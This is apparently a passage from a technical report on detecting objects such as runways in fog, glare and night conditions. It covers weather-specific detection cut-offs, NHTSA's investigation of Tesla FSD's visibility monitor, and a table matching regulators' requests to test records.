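On DAWN, a collection of real traffic images in bad weather, the separate cut-offs kept the average share of missed objects between 18.8% and 19.4% in fog, rain, snow and sand, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. With a single cut-off for all four conditions, the share in fog was 25.1%. On night images from BDD100K, a cut-off chosen on clear days left 28% to 36% of objects undetected. Cut-offs chosen for night conditions reduced this to no more than 20%, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

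The bound assumes that new images and calibration images are exchangeable, meaning they are as alike as if both had been drawn at random from the same pool. Weather easily breaks this assumption because it persists. A cut-off calibrated on a mixture of thin and thick fog may miss far more than 20% during an hour of thick fog. The bound also assumes that the system can identify which kind of weather it is in, but the researchers' attempts to recognise fog from the camera image alone failed.

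Lowering the cut-off can't recover objects that the detector never proposes. Between 11% and 18% of the objects had no matching box even at a cut-off of 0.001, so no cut-off could have met a limit of 10%, let alone the 1% in the runway example.

A landing system that reports only the most confident box would not report 117 runways. But when fog completely hides the real runway, a very low cut-off lets the system report a road or taxiway instead of nothing. This turns a missed runway into a false position, which is more dangerous. A landing test of this method should measure both recall and the number of false positions at each cut-off.

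The study proposes a second method in which the user states how many false alarms, λ, are worth accepting to avoid one miss. The software then keeps a box when its estimated probability of being a real object is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is 9.1% when λ is 10. In DAWN's fog, 17% of the boxes near this cut-off were real, so the software underestimated the probabilities and would discard boxes that it ought to keep. The researchers plan to add a guarantee on missed objects for this method but have not yet done so. Using separate cut-offs for each kind of weather did not lower the combined penalty for misses and false alarms, so the reason to use them is to limit misses in each condition.

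### The investigation of Tesla's monitor

Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, relies only on cameras. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added software that detects when camera visibility is too poor and warns the driver. This degradation detection system is a runtime monitor, and the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether it works.

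NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 based on four crash reports. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and says the agency will examine six more recent incidents.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. In Tesla's responses, NHTSA found further crashes in which the monitor warned the driver too late or not at all. In each of those, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. A driver could not have inferred the problem from the system's behaviour, because a car that has missed an obstacle drives as it would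 on an empty road.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed. NHTSA also notes Tesla's claim in an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates degradation from glare. This could help if the older software lost detail when turning sensor readings into pictures, but it would not remove the noise added by sunlight scattered in the lens. The claim does not cover fog or dust. Tesla has said that FSD requires "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel, according to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*. An attentive driver may see a hazard that the cameras miss, but the monitor is meant to tell the driver when that help is needed.

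Tesla's broader safety argument relies on averages. According to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), the company reports 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, and about 2.1 million for its cars driven manually with active safety features. Even if the comparison is fair, it combines all conditions, so good results in clear weather could hide poor ones in glare.

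The nine crashes in NHTSA's evidence show how the monitor can fail, but not how often, because nobody has published how many miles have been driven with FSD in fog or glare. Tesla told the agency that limits in its own data and labels prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

In a letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA still refers to an "alleged defect" (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It asks Tesla for the tests behind the photon-counting claim and for an internal Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us". It also asks why Tesla changed the degradation alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. The answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA gave Tesla more time for some of them (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

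Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (October 2026) described the investigation as continuing. The article concerns a Tesla that hit a parked police car in California shortly before midnight on 13 October. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played any part, so the crash is not yet evidence about the monitor.

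### What regulators ask to see

Tesla is legally required to answer NHTSA's letter and faces civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day if it doesn't. The letter applies to cars, but it is unusually specific about what a regulator wants to know about a camera system in poor visibility, so a team developing a landing system could use it as a checklist.

In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper that gives guidance on machine learning but is not a regulation. As Dario and colleagues quote it, EASA defines the operational design domain as the conditions in which a machine-learning component is "specifically designed to function as intended", including environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions. They also cite EASA's recommendation that training data represent this domain, and cite the agency on the need to detect images unlike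 the training data.

The table matches these requests with the test records that would answer them.

| Request | From | Test record |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest detection distance in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, with the severity | NHTSA | Response curves in metres of optical range or degrees of sun angle, with their uncertainty |
| Conditions in which the system continues, hands over control or can't recognise the problem | NHTSA | Operating limits, and results for detector and monitor under the same stressors |
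| Time from the appearance of the hazard to its recognition, the alert and the handover | NHTSA | Time-stamped video tests and simulated landings |
| The monitor's correct and false alarms, misses and cut-offs | NHTSA | Counts for each stressor and severity, with every change to the cut-off |
| Number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training, validation and test data | NHTSA | A list of images by condition, airport and approach |
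| Comparisons between software versions | NHTSA | The full set of stress tests, repeated after each retraining |
| A stated operational design domain | EASA | Limits for each condition, with the threshold and margins behind them |
| Training data that represent the domain | EASA | A coverage table that shows which combinations have few or no images |
| Detection of images unlike the training data | EASA | Stress tests of the image monitor, including false alarms on usable images |

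A single mAP score would not satisfy any of these requests. Several also depend on information that is hard to reconstruct later, such as the visibility during a flight or the software version that produced a result, so the team should record it with every test image and approach from the start. NHTSA also asks Tesla what it gave up when it reduced false braking, including any rise in missed hazards. To answer the equivalent question, a landing team would need counts of unnecessary and missed go-arounds from before and after each change to the monitor.
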